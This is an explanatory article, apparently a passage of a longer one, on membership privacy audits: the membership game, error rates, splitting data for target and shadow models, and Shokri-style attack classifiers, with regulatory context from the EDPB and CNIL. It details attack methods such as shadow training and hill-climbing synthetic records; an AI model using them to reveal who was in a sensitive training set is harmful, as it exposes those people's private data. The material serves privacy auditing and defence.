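# Membership privacy audits of machine-learning models: shadow training and the standard metrics

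## What a membership audit measures

A membership privacy audit measures how well someone who can query a trained machine-learning model, called the target model, can tell which records its developer used to train it. Records in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. The auditor takes records whose status is already known, guesses the status of each from the model's output, and counts how often the guesses are right. Companies run these audits on models in production, and researchers use them to compare defences. In Europe, the results also bear on whether data-protection law applies to a model.

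The audit matters most where membership alone is sensitive. Suppose a clinic that treats a single stigmatised disease trains a model on its patients' records to predict who will need a hospital stay within the year. An insurer has one person's age, weight, blood results and hospital stays, but no diagnosis. If the insurer can work out that this record was in the training set, it learns that the person has the disease, because every patient in the set does. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, gave the same warning about models that help to set a drug dose or find the genetic basis of a disease. By contrast, membership in the training set of a model built on a country's complete census would reveal nothing, because everyone already knows that everyone is in it.

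In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that membership inference attacks often pose a real danger, and warn that developers who defend against them may sacrifice accuracy for nothing. They argue that unless the training set covers a whole population, someone else may share the details the attacker knows, so a patient suspected of being in the data can plausibly deny it. This objection is strong when the attacker knows an age, a sex and a postcode. It is weaker when the attacker knows twenty blood results, which hardly any two people share, but few attackers have that much information, and Jebreel and colleagues consider attacks that assume it contrived. How worrying an audit result is therefore depends a good deal on how detailed a record the attacker can reasonably be assumed to have.

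### Why a model behaves differently on its training records

The clinic's model takes a patient's record and returns a probability for each possible answer, here "hospital stay" and "no hospital stay". The probability on an answer is the model's confidence in it. The loss is a penalty for error. For models that sort inputs into classes, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so a probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02 and a probability of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss on the training records, but does not do this for anyone else's record. Members therefore tend to have lower loss and higher confidence than comparable people outside the training set.

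Some of that fall in loss comes from patterns that hold for patients in general, and these lower the loss just as much for patients outside the training data. The rest comes from fitting the peculiarities of individual records. CNIL, France's data-protection authority, illustrates the difference in *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for companies to test an audit tool. It contrasts a model that learns the general structure of a human face with one that learns the exact face of individual no. 4589. A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data from the same population, and the difference is its generalisation gap. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, showed that overfitting is sufficient for an attacker to infer membership.

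They also showed that a model can leak membership without overfitting. They trained image-recognition networks with a malicious procedure that a dishonest software supplier might slip in. The networks lost very little accuracy, yet the attacker could tell from their outputs which records were in the training data, however well the networks generalised. A small gap between training and test performance therefore does not prove that nothing leaks. Honest training can also leak despite a small gap, though less severely, because the gap is an average and models tend to memorise unusual records first. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognises household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few homes in the training data own a certain appliance, the model may be markedly more confident about those homes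 than about other owners, and an attacker can use this to find out which households took part.

Members of the training set tend to have lower loss than non-members, but there are exceptions. A model trained on a clinic's records may make a confident and correct prediction for a typical patient who never visited the clinic, and may have a high loss on a member with an unusual history. An attacker who treats low loss as a sign of membership will misclassify both patients, so an audit has to count errors over many records.

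### The membership game

Yeom and colleagues turned the question into a game between a referee and an adversary. One round goes like this:

1. The referee draws a training set at random from a population of records.
2. The referee trains the target model on it.
3. The referee flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
4. On heads, the referee picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the population.
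5. The adversary receives the record and may query the model. The adversary also knows the size of the training set and the make-up of the population.
6. The adversary answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

An adversary who ignores the model wins half the rounds in the long run. The amount by which an adversary's win rate exceeds one half measures the leak, and membership advantage rescales that amount so that blind guessing scores zero and perfect play scores one. The formal game trains a new model in every round, which would take far too much compute in practice. An auditor usually has one target model and repeats only the last four steps, so the result describes that model, not the training procedure.

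On tails in step 4, the referee draws from the whole population, including the training set, so a "fresh" record is occasionally a member. Yeom and colleagues rejected drawing only from people outside the training set because that would let the adversary beat chance without using the model. Suppose, as an invented extreme case, that the records are so coarse that half the population share an identical one. A training set of a hundred people will almost certainly contain it. If the referee excluded training records on tails, this common record could appear only on heads. An adversary who called it a member and everything else a non-member would win all the tails rounds and about half the heads rounds, or about three quarters of all rounds, using only background knowledge.

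Under Yeom and colleagues' rule, a random pick from a random training set has exactly the same distribution as a random draw from the population. The record alone therefore carries no information about the coin flip, and any success rate above half must come through the model. However, the adversary gets no credit for recognising a fresh draw that happens to be in the training set, so even a perfect adversary falls short of a perfect score by the probability of that coincidence. That probability is minute when records are detailed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) instead excludes training records on tails. The choice hardly matters for photographs, which are practically unique, but it can matter for a table of patients with a few rounded columns.

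### Counting the guesses

Suppose the clinic's auditor tests 100 members and 100 non-members and gets these counts, which are invented:

| | Declared member | Declared non-member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Non-members | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of members that the auditor declared members: 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the auditor declared members: 20 out of 100, or 20%. In the clinic's case, those 20 are people with no connection to the clinic whom an insurer would wrongly take for patients. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of declared members who are members: 60 out of 80, or 75%. The insurer would care about precision when deciding whether to believe a particular "yes".

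Each of the two rates is calculated from one row of the table, so neither changes if the auditor tests more non-members. Precision is calculated from a column, so it falls as non-members are added. An insurer that screened a whole city would test far more non-members than members, and at the same 20% false-positive rate, false alarms would far outnumber the real patients it flagged.

The auditor can fill in this table because the clinic has the list of training records. The insurer has only its guesses and can't check them. It also has no obvious way to decide how low a loss must be to suggest membership. Shokri and colleagues addressed this problem by having the attacker train "shadow" models that imitate the target. The attacker chooses the shadow models' training records, so it can learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. Auditors commonly train shadow models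 too, even though they have the target's membership list. Tuning the decision rule on that list would use information that an outsider doesn't have, so they use the list only to score the guesses.

An auditor must also specify what the imagined attacker can see. A black-box attacker gives the model records and reads its output, which may be a full set of probabilities or only the top prediction. A white-box attacker can also inspect the model's parameters.

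### Other attacks on training data

Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. In data extraction, the attacker starts without the record and recovers it from the model. An attacker who has generated many plausible candidates still needs a membership test to pick out the real training records. Model inversion, as Carlini and colleagues use the term, recovers the general features of a class, such as those of a typical patient the clinic's model labels "hospital stay". The result need not match any actual patient.

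Attribute inference is easier to confuse with a membership leak. The attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to infer the rest, for example a patient's genotype from the other entries in a medical file. This can succeed even if the model has not leaked its training data, because a real correlation it has learned between visible traits and a genetic disposition also holds for people whose data the developer never had. Shokri and colleagues point out that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent this. Yeom and colleagues therefore count only how much better the attacker does on training records than on people in general.

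They proved that any attacker with this extra success in attribute inference can also win the membership game more often than chance, but they had no comparable proof in the other direction. Membership is therefore the sensible thing to test first, because if no adversary could beat the game, none could gain the extra success either. A real audit tries only a few adversaries, so it can't show that every adversary would fail.

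### From pooled DNA to models

The question came from genetics. Researchers looking for the genes behind a disease used to publish pooled figures: for hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ, how frequent each variant was among the patients. Geneticists assumed that nobody could find an individual in such figures. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that one can. For each position *j* they took the person's own variant frequency Y (0, 0.5 or 1), the frequency M in the pool and the frequency Pop in a reference population, and computed

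D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|.

The result is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference. A single position gives almost no evidence, but everyone who contributes to a pool shifts its frequencies slightly towards their own genotype, and across some 500,000 positions these shifts add up to a clear signal. In laboratory mixtures, the method detected people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA. The reference population must have the same ancestry as the pool, or the method may detect a person's ancestry rather than their presence in the pool. An auditor of models runs the same risk when the non-members differ in kind from the members. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, responded by restricting access to pooled frequency data, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*.

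Shokri and colleagues described their problem as essentially the same, except that the attacker has no published statistics and must query a model of unknown structure. The models they attacked included ones they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. On a Texas hospital-discharge dataset, they guessed membership with over 70% accuracy.

### Who uses the audits

By 2021 membership inference was by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy, according to Carlini and colleagues. The main alternatives require a developer to plant artificial records in the training data or otherwise change how the model is trained, which takes effort up front. Two open-source libraries did much to spread the practice: ML Privacy Meter, by Murakonda and Shokri, and the testing tools that Song and Marn wrote for Google's TensorFlow Privacy. Jebreel and colleagues report that the US standards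 agency NIST and the British data-protection regulator, the ICO, both regard membership inference as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data.

Membership audits can matter legally in the European Union, whose data-protection law, the GDPR, does not cover anonymous information. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, whether a trained model always counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answers that it does not, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, by means reasonably likely to be used must be insignificant. The EDPB names membership inference among the attacks that developers may test against, and it wants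 documentation of who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. It adds that passing the tests shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities may accept different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can access.

Under the opinion, the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". A table like the clinic's cannot show this, because the clinic's 60% is an average over a hundred patients, and one patient with a rare history may be much easier to spot than the average suggests.

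CNIL's guidance puts the opinion into practical terms. CNIL expects attack test results in most cases where a developer claims that a model is anonymous, and lists the warning signs that make testing necessary: rare or duplicated records, many parameters for the amount of data, overfitting, or training without a safeguard such as differential privacy, which limits how far any one record can affect the result. One sign can be enough, as in CNIL's example of a model that predicts lung-cancer risk from patients' location, medical history and habits, where it considers testing necessary simply because some areas contributed few patients. CNIL advises developers to start with easy attacks, move on to harder ones, and recheck their conclusions as techniques improve.

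Companies have found this hard to do with research code. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project to build a common audit library with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital-regulation unit PEReN and a research programme led by the computer-science institute Inria. The partners published the first version on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). About thirty companies had tried it before its release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*, and the partners caution that a clean result cannot rule out a leak. The application form for testers included a question about whether the company could supply shadow models alongside the target model and, if not, whether the obstacle was computing power, code or the software framework.

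## Dividing the data into members, non-members and shadow sets

An auditor works out a decision rule on shadow models and then tries it on the target model. Both steps need members and non-members, so the auditor divides the data into four sets. Suppose that the clinic has 40,000 patient records (an invented number, like the others in this example). The auditor shuffles them and deals them into four sets of 10,000:

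| Set | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|
| Target members | Has the clinic train the target model on them, and later counts how many the rule flags |
| Target non-members | Keeps them away from the target model until the test, then counts how many the rule flags by mistake |
| Shadow members | Trains a shadow model on them and collects its outputs, as examples of a model's output on its training records |
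| Shadow non-members | Runs them through the finished shadow model, as examples of a model's output on new records |

A record cannot be both a member and a non-member of the same model, so the two sets for each model, target or shadow, must not overlap. Different shadow models can share records, and usually have to. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on US census data, each with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. These sets held 400,000 records in total, counting repeats, but only 28,842 records were left after the target's 20,000 were set aside, so each was used about 14 times on average. A record that was a member for one shadow model was often a non-member for another.

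The clinic also needs some records outside the 40,000 to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep. These records influence the model even though it never trains on them, so they are not clean non-members. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2023), Tan, LeJeune and colleagues chose between saved versions of their image models using 10,000 pictures that they left out of every attack.

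### How far the shadow data may overlap the target's

Shokri and colleagues did not train or test any shadow model on records from either of the target's sets. This split suits an attacker with a separate sample from the same population, such as a second clinic that treats the same disease. An attacker without one can try synthetic records. But the split leaves only a quarter of the clinic's records for training the target. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* that models trained on more data tend to be less vulnerable. A target trained on 10,000 records will therefore probably leak more than the model the clinic would like to deploy, which would be trained on all 40,000.

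Li and colleagues used a split that needs fewer records. They set aside 5,000 records for evaluation and divided the rest into two pools. The target trains on a random half of the evaluation set and takes the rest of its training records from one pool. Each shadow model trains on its own random half of the evaluation set and takes the rest from the other pool. With 50 shadow models, each evaluation record is in about 25 training sets and missing from about 25, so the auditor can see what difference that record makes. The attacker is assumed to have the 5,000 evaluation records, without knowing which of them the target trained on, and a separate sample from the population. This assumes only slightly more than the membership game, where the attacker already has the record in question.

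Carlini and colleagues trained the target on a random half of a dataset and each shadow model on another random half of the same dataset, chosen so that every record was in exactly half of the shadow training sets. The records left out of the target's half are its non-members. Tan and colleagues did much the same with 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, training 50 target models and 50 shadow models on 25,000 random images each. In this setup, the attacker holds a list that contains the whole training set and only has to work out which half it is. Carlini and colleagues call this a "strong assumption", which they made mainly because some of their datasets were small.

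The split need not be even, which helps if the model was trained on nearly all the data. Carlini and colleagues also attacked published models that someone else had trained on 50,000 of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained 256 shadow models on random sets of 50,000 images, so each image was used to train 213 of them on average and left out of 43. The clinic could do the same with a production model trained on 35,000 of its 40,000 records, though it would have only 5,000 non-members to test.

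For a target trained on 10,000 records, the three designs compare like this:

| Design | Fewest records needed | Records tested | Target members that one shadow model also trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets (Shokri and colleagues) | 40,000 | 20,000 | None |
| Shared evaluation set (Li and colleagues) | 20,000 | 5,000 | About 1,250 |
| Random halves (Carlini and colleagues) | 20,000 | 20,000 | About 5,000 |

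Carlini and colleagues used CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 images, to test whether overlap between the shadow models' training data and the target's helps the attacker. The attack did equally well whether the shadow models drew on the full set or only on images that the target had not used. But each model trained on 50,000 images, so a shadow model drawn from the full set shared less than a fifth of the target's training images on average. With random halves, it would share half. Overlap may therefore matter more in small datasets, and Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that drawing large random subsets from one finite pool inflates estimates of vulnerability.

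The clinic's 40,000 records are enough for separate sets, which give the fairest estimate of what an outsider could do. If the clinic wants to know which patients are most exposed, it is better to train each shadow model on a random half of the records, because every patient's record is then used to train some shadow models and left out of others.

### Why the test uses equal numbers

If the auditor tested 10,000 members and 30,000 non-members, a rule that always answered "non-member" would be right 75% of the time. With equal numbers, that rule and a coin toss would each be right 50% of the time, so accuracy reliably above 50% would have to come from information in the records or in the model's output on them.

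Shokri and colleagues chose equal numbers of members and non-members "to maximize the uncertainty of inference". With an even split, an attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty about each record's membership. With three non-members for every member, the uncertainty falls to 0.81 bits, because "non-member" is already a good guess. Li and colleagues give the more practical reason that no particular proportion of members is natural for a test, so an even split at least favours neither answer. A real attacker may face different odds. For an insurer screening a whole city, for example, members would be rare.

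Some datasets are too small to divide evenly. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, trained a model on all 303 heart patients from a Cleveland hospital and used 617 patients from three other hospitals as non-members. They reported the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which does not depend on the proportion of members. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals.

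### When the sets themselves differ

Suppose the clinic trains on all 10,000 of its records and borrows 10,000 non-members from a general hospital. 30% of the clinic's patients had a hospital stay within the year, compared with 10% of the hospital's. An attacker who ignores the model and calls everyone with a hospital stay a member classifies 3,000 members and 9,000 non-members correctly, which gives 60% accuracy without any leakage from the model. Taking the two sets from different years can have the same effect, for example if the laboratory changed its equipment in between. So can preparing them differently, such as filling in missing blood results in only one set.

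*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) requires that the data used to build the attack and the data used to test it both resemble the training data. It gives the example of a flawed test in which all members are red and all non-members are blue. Data that meets the requirement is called matched data, and the simplest way to get it is to prepare all the records in one pool the same way, then split the pool at random.

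Humphries and colleagues conclude that random splits understate the danger of membership attacks. They compared attacks on members and non-members from different sources, such as different hospitals or health regions, with attacks on the same records after mixing them, splitting them at random and retraining the model. The attacks did markedly better before the mixing. When the researchers used a clustering algorithm to make the two groups as unlike as possible, an attack could reach perfect accuracy even on a model trained with differential privacy, which puts no useful limit on the combined influence of thousands of similar records. In their version of the membership game, the attacker does not know in advance which source supplied the training data and could only guess without the model, so any success must come from the model.

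That argument is sound, but the leaked information is largely about the training set as a whole. If a model reveals that its data came from Cleveland, it reveals this just as much for Cleveland patients whom the developer left out. The test includes no such patients, so it cannot distinguish being in the training set from having gone to that hospital. An auditor could distinguish them by testing three groups: members, patients of the same hospital who were not in the training set, and patients from elsewhere. For the clinic there is little to distinguish, because everyone knows whose patients it trained on.

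The opposite objection is that matched data makes the test pointless. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) considers a model trained only on people with lung cancer. If the non-members also have lung cancer, learning who was in the training set reveals nothing about anyone's health. The same is true of the clinic's 40,000 records. In the earlier table of 200 guesses, the non-members were strangers to the clinic, but in the matched audit they are patients with the same disease whom the clinic left out of training.

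The audit uses left-out patients as non-members, although an insurer may also test people who were never patients. This is because the auditor wants to measure how much the model adds to what the insurer can already see. If the non-members were strangers, the result would also include the ordinary differences between sick people's blood results and everyone else's, which the insurer could see without the model. A good score against left-out patients is evidence that the model reacts to its own training records, but the audit's accuracy is not the insurer's success rate, which also depends on who else the insurer tests.

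Shadow data that differs from the target's data usually hides leakage, because the auditor has tuned the attack on models unlike the target. Shokri and colleagues tested this on records of places that people in Bangkok had visited. When they replaced 10% of the entries in the shadow data with random values, precision fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%, but at 20% it fell to 61.3%. Carlini and colleagues attacked a model trained on CIFAR-10 with shadow models trained on pictures from a different collection. The attack caught fewer members at low false-positive rates, although its average performance over all thresholds improved, for reasons they could not explain. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) investigates the case where an attacker has no examples of certain classes. An audit with perfectly matched shadow data therefore gives the attacker an advantage, which is sensible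 if the aim is to find leaks.

### A check that leaves out the model

The auditor can test whether members and non-members match by training a classifier that never sees the target model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight published test sets. For the clinic, the procedure would be:

1. Take the 10,000 target members and 10,000 target non-members in exactly the form the audit uses, including the outcome, and label each record "member" or "non-member".
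2. Choose 80% of each set at random and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the record alone.
3. Let the classifier guess the labels of the other 4,000 records. Its score on the records it trained on is worthless, because it can always find quirks that happen to fit them.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.
5. Compare the average with 50%. With 4,000 records, chance alone can move a single result by about 1.6 percentage points either way.
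6. Look separately at the records the classifier is surest about, and check whether it picks out some members with hardly any false alarms.

The last step matters because members and non-members can look alike on average while some members remain identifiable. For one test set of captioned images, the non-members' foreign captions were translated into English, and only images whose captions a classifier could hardly sort into members and non-members on average were kept. Das and colleagues found that certain characters, including some Russian letters, were still much more common among the members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their classifier identified 8.9% of members without access to any model, while the best published attack with access to the model identified 2.5%.

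A classifier shouldn't be able to tell apart two sets from one random split. If it can, something probably happened to one set after the split, or a column such as a patient number reveals which set a record belongs to. Detectable differences are more likely when the auditor has had to collect non-members afterwards. This often happens with large language models, where researchers use newer texts as non-members and the dates alone can separate the sets. A score of 50% shows only that this particular classifier found no difference, so the sets may still not match. Das and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple, so a more capable one might find more.

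If the sets fail and the auditor can't replace them, the auditor can use a second form of the check. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which covers detecting whether a developer trained on a whole dataset, repeats the audit on a "blind" model that trained on none of the records under test. Any success against the blind model must come from differences in the data, so only the excess success against the target counts as leakage. If the attack scored 66% on the clinic's model and 58% on a blind model, only the eight-point difference would be evidence of leakage. This correction is rough, because the attack may not use clues from the data and clues from the model's training independently, but it measures the differences that the attack can exploit. With separate sets it takes almost no extra work, because every shadow model is already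 blind to the target's members and non-members. The auditor only has to hold out one shadow model when deriving the attack rule.

### Duplicates, and patients with several records

A random split can go wrong if the data contains copies. Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 target non-members are identical to target members. The model's output on a copy is the same as on the original, so no attack can tell them apart. An otherwise perfect attack would flag all 1,000, and the auditor would count them as false alarms and report 95% accuracy instead of 100%. If copies end up in the shadow sets, the shadow models train on some of the target's own records, and the sets are no longer separate.

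Humphries and colleagues used only some of the columns in their data, which produced repeated rows, and they kept one copy of each. This is simple, but if the real training set contains duplicates, removing them produces a different model, and models are especially likely to memorise duplicated records. The clinic can avoid the problem by keeping the duplicates and putting all copies of a record in the same set.

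Near-copies are harder to handle, especially in text. *Position* (2025), a paper on research into attacks on language models, notes that a model could reproduce much of the plot of Harry Potter without training on the book, because reviews and encyclopaedia articles also describe it. In such cases, the line between member and non-member is unclear.

The same difficulty arises when one person has several records. If the clinic writes a new record for each year of treatment, a patient treated for two years has two similar records. Assigning records at random to four sets separates the two in about three cases out of four. In one case out of eight, one record becomes a target member and the other a target non-member. The model may have learned this patient's peculiarities and be almost as confident about the non-member record as about the member record. If the rule flags the non-member record,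 the auditor counts a mistake, but an insurer who concluded from the flag that the patient's data was in the training set would be right.

The auditor therefore has to decide whether the question is about a record or about a person. For most people whose data a clinic holds, the question that matters is about the person, so the auditor should randomly assign patients instead of records, keeping all of a patient's data in one set. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) uses 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, many of which show the same lesion as another, and keeps all photographs of a lesion on the same side of the split. A patient with two lesions could still appear on both sides.

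The model-free check also needs a careful split between its training and test data. Das and colleagues trained a classifier to separate passages from books in a language model's training data from passages of newer books. Given one passage of each kind, it ranked the member passage higher 91.4% of the time. This fell to 80.3% when they kept any author from appearing in both the classifier's training and test data, which suggests that part of the original score came from recognising particular books and authors.

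Even splitting the data by patient does not determine how much an attacker must know about a patient to infer membership. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which tests a model trained on patients' medical histories, argues that auditors should find out which details about a patient reveal membership. Under its standard, a model fails if those details also identify one individual, as a unique diagnosis would.

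## Training shadow models and an attack classifier

With the records divided, the clinic's auditor needs a rule that turns the target model's output on a record into "member" or "non-member". Shokri and colleagues used machine learning to find one. They trained an attack classifier on the outputs of shadow models. The protocol in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* has five steps:

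1. Train several shadow models, each on its own training set, in the same way as the developer trained the target. If a commercial service built the target from uploaded data, upload the shadow data to the same service.
2. Query each shadow model on every record in its training set. Store the probabilities it returns, together with the record's true class and the label "in".
3. Query each shadow model on an equal number of records that it did not train on, and store the results with the label "out".
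4. Sort the stored rows by true class. For each class, train a separate attack classifier to predict "in" or "out" from the probabilities.
5. Query the target on a record under test, and pass the output to the attack classifier for that record's true class. The classifier returns the probability that the record is a member.

The researchers used small neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 units for most of their attack classifiers. An attack classifier built by Google's commercial service also worked, although the researchers could not see what type of model it was.

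For the clinic, the stored rows might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| True class | Probability of "hospital stay" | Probability of "no hospital stay" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 0.93 | 0.07 | In |
| Hospital stay | 0.41 | 0.59 | Out |
| No hospital stay | 0.02 | 0.98 | In |
| No hospital stay | 0.10 | 0.90 | Out |

One shadow model with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members gives 20,000 such rows. Since 30% of the clinic's patients had a hospital stay, 6,000 rows go to one attack classifier and 14,000 to the other. The split by class matters because a model usually gives the correct answer a lower probability when the outcome is the rarer one, even for patients it trained on. In the table, a probability of 0.92 on the correct answer would suggest a member among patients who had a hospital stay, but a non-member among those who did not.

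The clinic's two probabilities always add up to one, so the output contains only one independent number. An attack classifier that receives one number can do little more than choose a cut-off, which the auditor could set directly. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the lack of information in two-class outputs may be one reason their attack failed, with a precision of 50.3%, on a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. The other possible reason is that the model hardly overfitted, since it was right about 84.8% of its training records and 84.2% of new ones.

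### Why the rule carries over to the target

The attack classifier learns from the shadow models' outputs, not the target's, so it works on the target only if members and non-members differ in much the same way in both. Shokri and colleagues justify this assumption empirically. They found that similar models trained on similar data through the same service behave similarly, and their attacks succeeded.

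The attack classifier is trained on model outputs rather than patient records, so it can't memorise who was in a shadow model's training set. It can only learn general patterns, such as that members with a hospital stay tend to get a probability above 0.85 on the right answer. These patterns can apply to a patient whose record no shadow model used. But the classifier applies the same rule to every patient in a class, so it misclassifies typical non-members and unusual members.

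### What the attack achieved in 2017

The best-known results come from shopping records. Shokri and colleagues took the purchase histories of 197,324 shoppers, reduced each to 600 yes-or-no entries, one per product, and clustered the shoppers into 100 "purchase styles". They then used Google's and Amazon's services to train models that predicted a shopper's style, using the same 10,000 records for each, and attacked those models with the help of 20 shadow models. The attack's median score across the 100 styles was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon's default settings.

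The paper's introduction calls these figures accuracy, but they are medians of per-class precision, with recall close to 100%. The difference is considerable. On CIFAR-10 with 15,000 training images, median precision was 71% and recall was almost 100%. Suppose the attacker tests 100 members and 100 non-members. The attack flags nearly all the members, and if they make up 71% of the flagged records, it flags about 141 records in total. The other 41 are non-members, so the false-positive rate is about 41%. By the same arithmetic, the false-positive rate for the typical class was about 35% in Amazon's default model and about 6% in Google's.

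On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images instead of 10, the attack's median precision was 97% even with the largest training set, of 29,540 images. But the target model was very poor, classifying only 20% of new images correctly, compared with 60% for the CIFAR-10 target.

The hospital data is closer to the clinic's case. It consists of 67,330 records of Texas hospital stays, each listing diagnoses, causes of injury and general details such as age and length of stay. The target, built by Google's service from 10,000 of these records, predicted which of 100 procedures was the patient's main one. It was right for 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones. Attack precision was above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them, but only 65.7% overall, so the "over 70%" in the introduction seems to describe the median procedure. The attack did better against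 a neural network that the researchers trained themselves on the same kind of data, with 83% of guesses correct. When that network returned only the most likely procedure, without probabilities, 73% of the attack's guesses were still correct, because the network made different mistakes on members and non-members.

Overfitting alone did not explain how much a model leaked. On the shopping records, Google's model was 34 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. The gaps for Amazon's two models were 47 and 50 points, yet Google's model leaked the most. The type of model evidently matters too, which is a good reason to train shadow models of the same type as the target.

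The number of classes also seemed to matter. When the researchers sorted the same shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 styles, the attack's precision against Google's models was 50.5%, 55.0%, 59.0%, 86.0% and 93.5%, respectively. A model with two outputs, like the clinic's, might therefore be hard to attack this way. But the two-style model also classified 98.4% of new shoppers correctly, against 65.9% for the 100-style model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer classes from that of less overfitting.

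### Shadow data for an attacker without real records

The clinic's auditor has real patient records for the shadow models. An outsider may have none, and Shokri and colleagues tried three substitutes.

An attacker who knows how common each value is in the population can make up records by drawing each value independently at its known frequency. The researchers generated 187,300 shoppers this way and trained 20 shadow models on them. Each product is about as common among these shoppers as among real ones, but the combinations are unrealistic. For example, a made-up shopper who buys nappies is no more likely than any other to buy baby food.

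An attacker who knows only the format of the records can use the target model to find plausible ones by hill climbing. To make a record for a shopper of style 12, for example, the attacker starts with random yes-or-no entries and asks the target for the probability of style 12. The attacker then changes 128 randomly chosen entries and keeps the new version if the probability is at least as high. After ten failures in a row, the attacker halves the number of entries to change, down to a minimum of four. Once style 12 is the target's top answer with a probability above 0.2, the attacker accepts the record with a chance equal to that probability, and otherwise keeps searching. Each record took 156 queries on average. The researchers trained eight shadow models on 30,000 such records, which took about 4.7 million queries to make.

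The shadow models' members and non-members come from the same synthetic pool, and the target is fairly confident about every record in it. The attack classifier therefore has to learn more than that confidence means membership. It has to find what distinguishes the records a model trained on from others that look just as typical.

The table below gives the results against Google's shopping model. Its last two columns are calculated from precision and recall, assuming the overall figures combine equal numbers of members and non-members.

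| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% | 7% | 96% |
| Independent draws from known frequencies | 79.5% | 99.1% | 26% | 87% |
| Hill climbing on the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | 6% | 73% |

The 90% accuracy that the introduction reports for fully synthetic data is the precision in the bottom row, and the attack missed almost half of the members. The crude independent draws led to more correct guesses than hill climbing did, but hill climbing was better for an attacker who wants to trust a "yes", though not in every class. Its precision fell below 10% for a few styles that each made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, because the target had trained on too few such shoppers for the search to find realistic ones.

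The last substitute is a noisy version of real data, as in the Bangkok test. Recall in that test stayed at 98% or more at every noise level, so the noise weakened the attack by adding false alarms rather than by making it miss members.

Neither synthetic method would suit the clinic's records well. Independent draws would produce patients whose age, weight and blood results were unrelated. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *ML-Leaks* that hill climbing is efficient only for yes-or-no entries, and that millions of queries would be expensive and might alert the service.

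### One shadow model and unrelated data

To show that an attacker needs much less than the original design uses, Salem and colleagues trained one shadow model and one attack classifier for all classes. The classifier received only the three highest probabilities in the target's output, sorted from high to low, so the attack did not require the record's true class. On CIFAR-100 this attack reached 95% precision and 95% recall, compared with 95% and 94% for the original design, which used ten shadow models and 100 attack classifiers.

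Salem and colleagues then trained the shadow model on data unrelated to the target's. Because the sorted probabilities do not refer to particular classes, an attack classifier trained on the outputs of a model of newsgroup posts can be used on a model of photographs. With a shadow model of newsgroup posts, the attack reached 94% precision and 93% recall against the CIFAR-100 target. To explain this, they plotted the sorted probabilities of members and non-members from both models together. The members formed one cluster and the non-members another, with the same boundary for both datasets. For handwritten digits and shopping records there were no clear clusters, and the attack did not transfer between them.

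These results are less general than they look. The CIFAR-100 target was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones, so almost any sensible rule would separate the two groups. The paper's summary comparison also uses the best-performing shadow dataset for each target, which a real attacker would not know in advance. On Google's service, when the target was a model trained on shopping records, replacing matched shadow data with records of places people had visited lowered the attack's precision from 90% to 80% and its recall from 89% to 78%.

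### How many shadow models are enough

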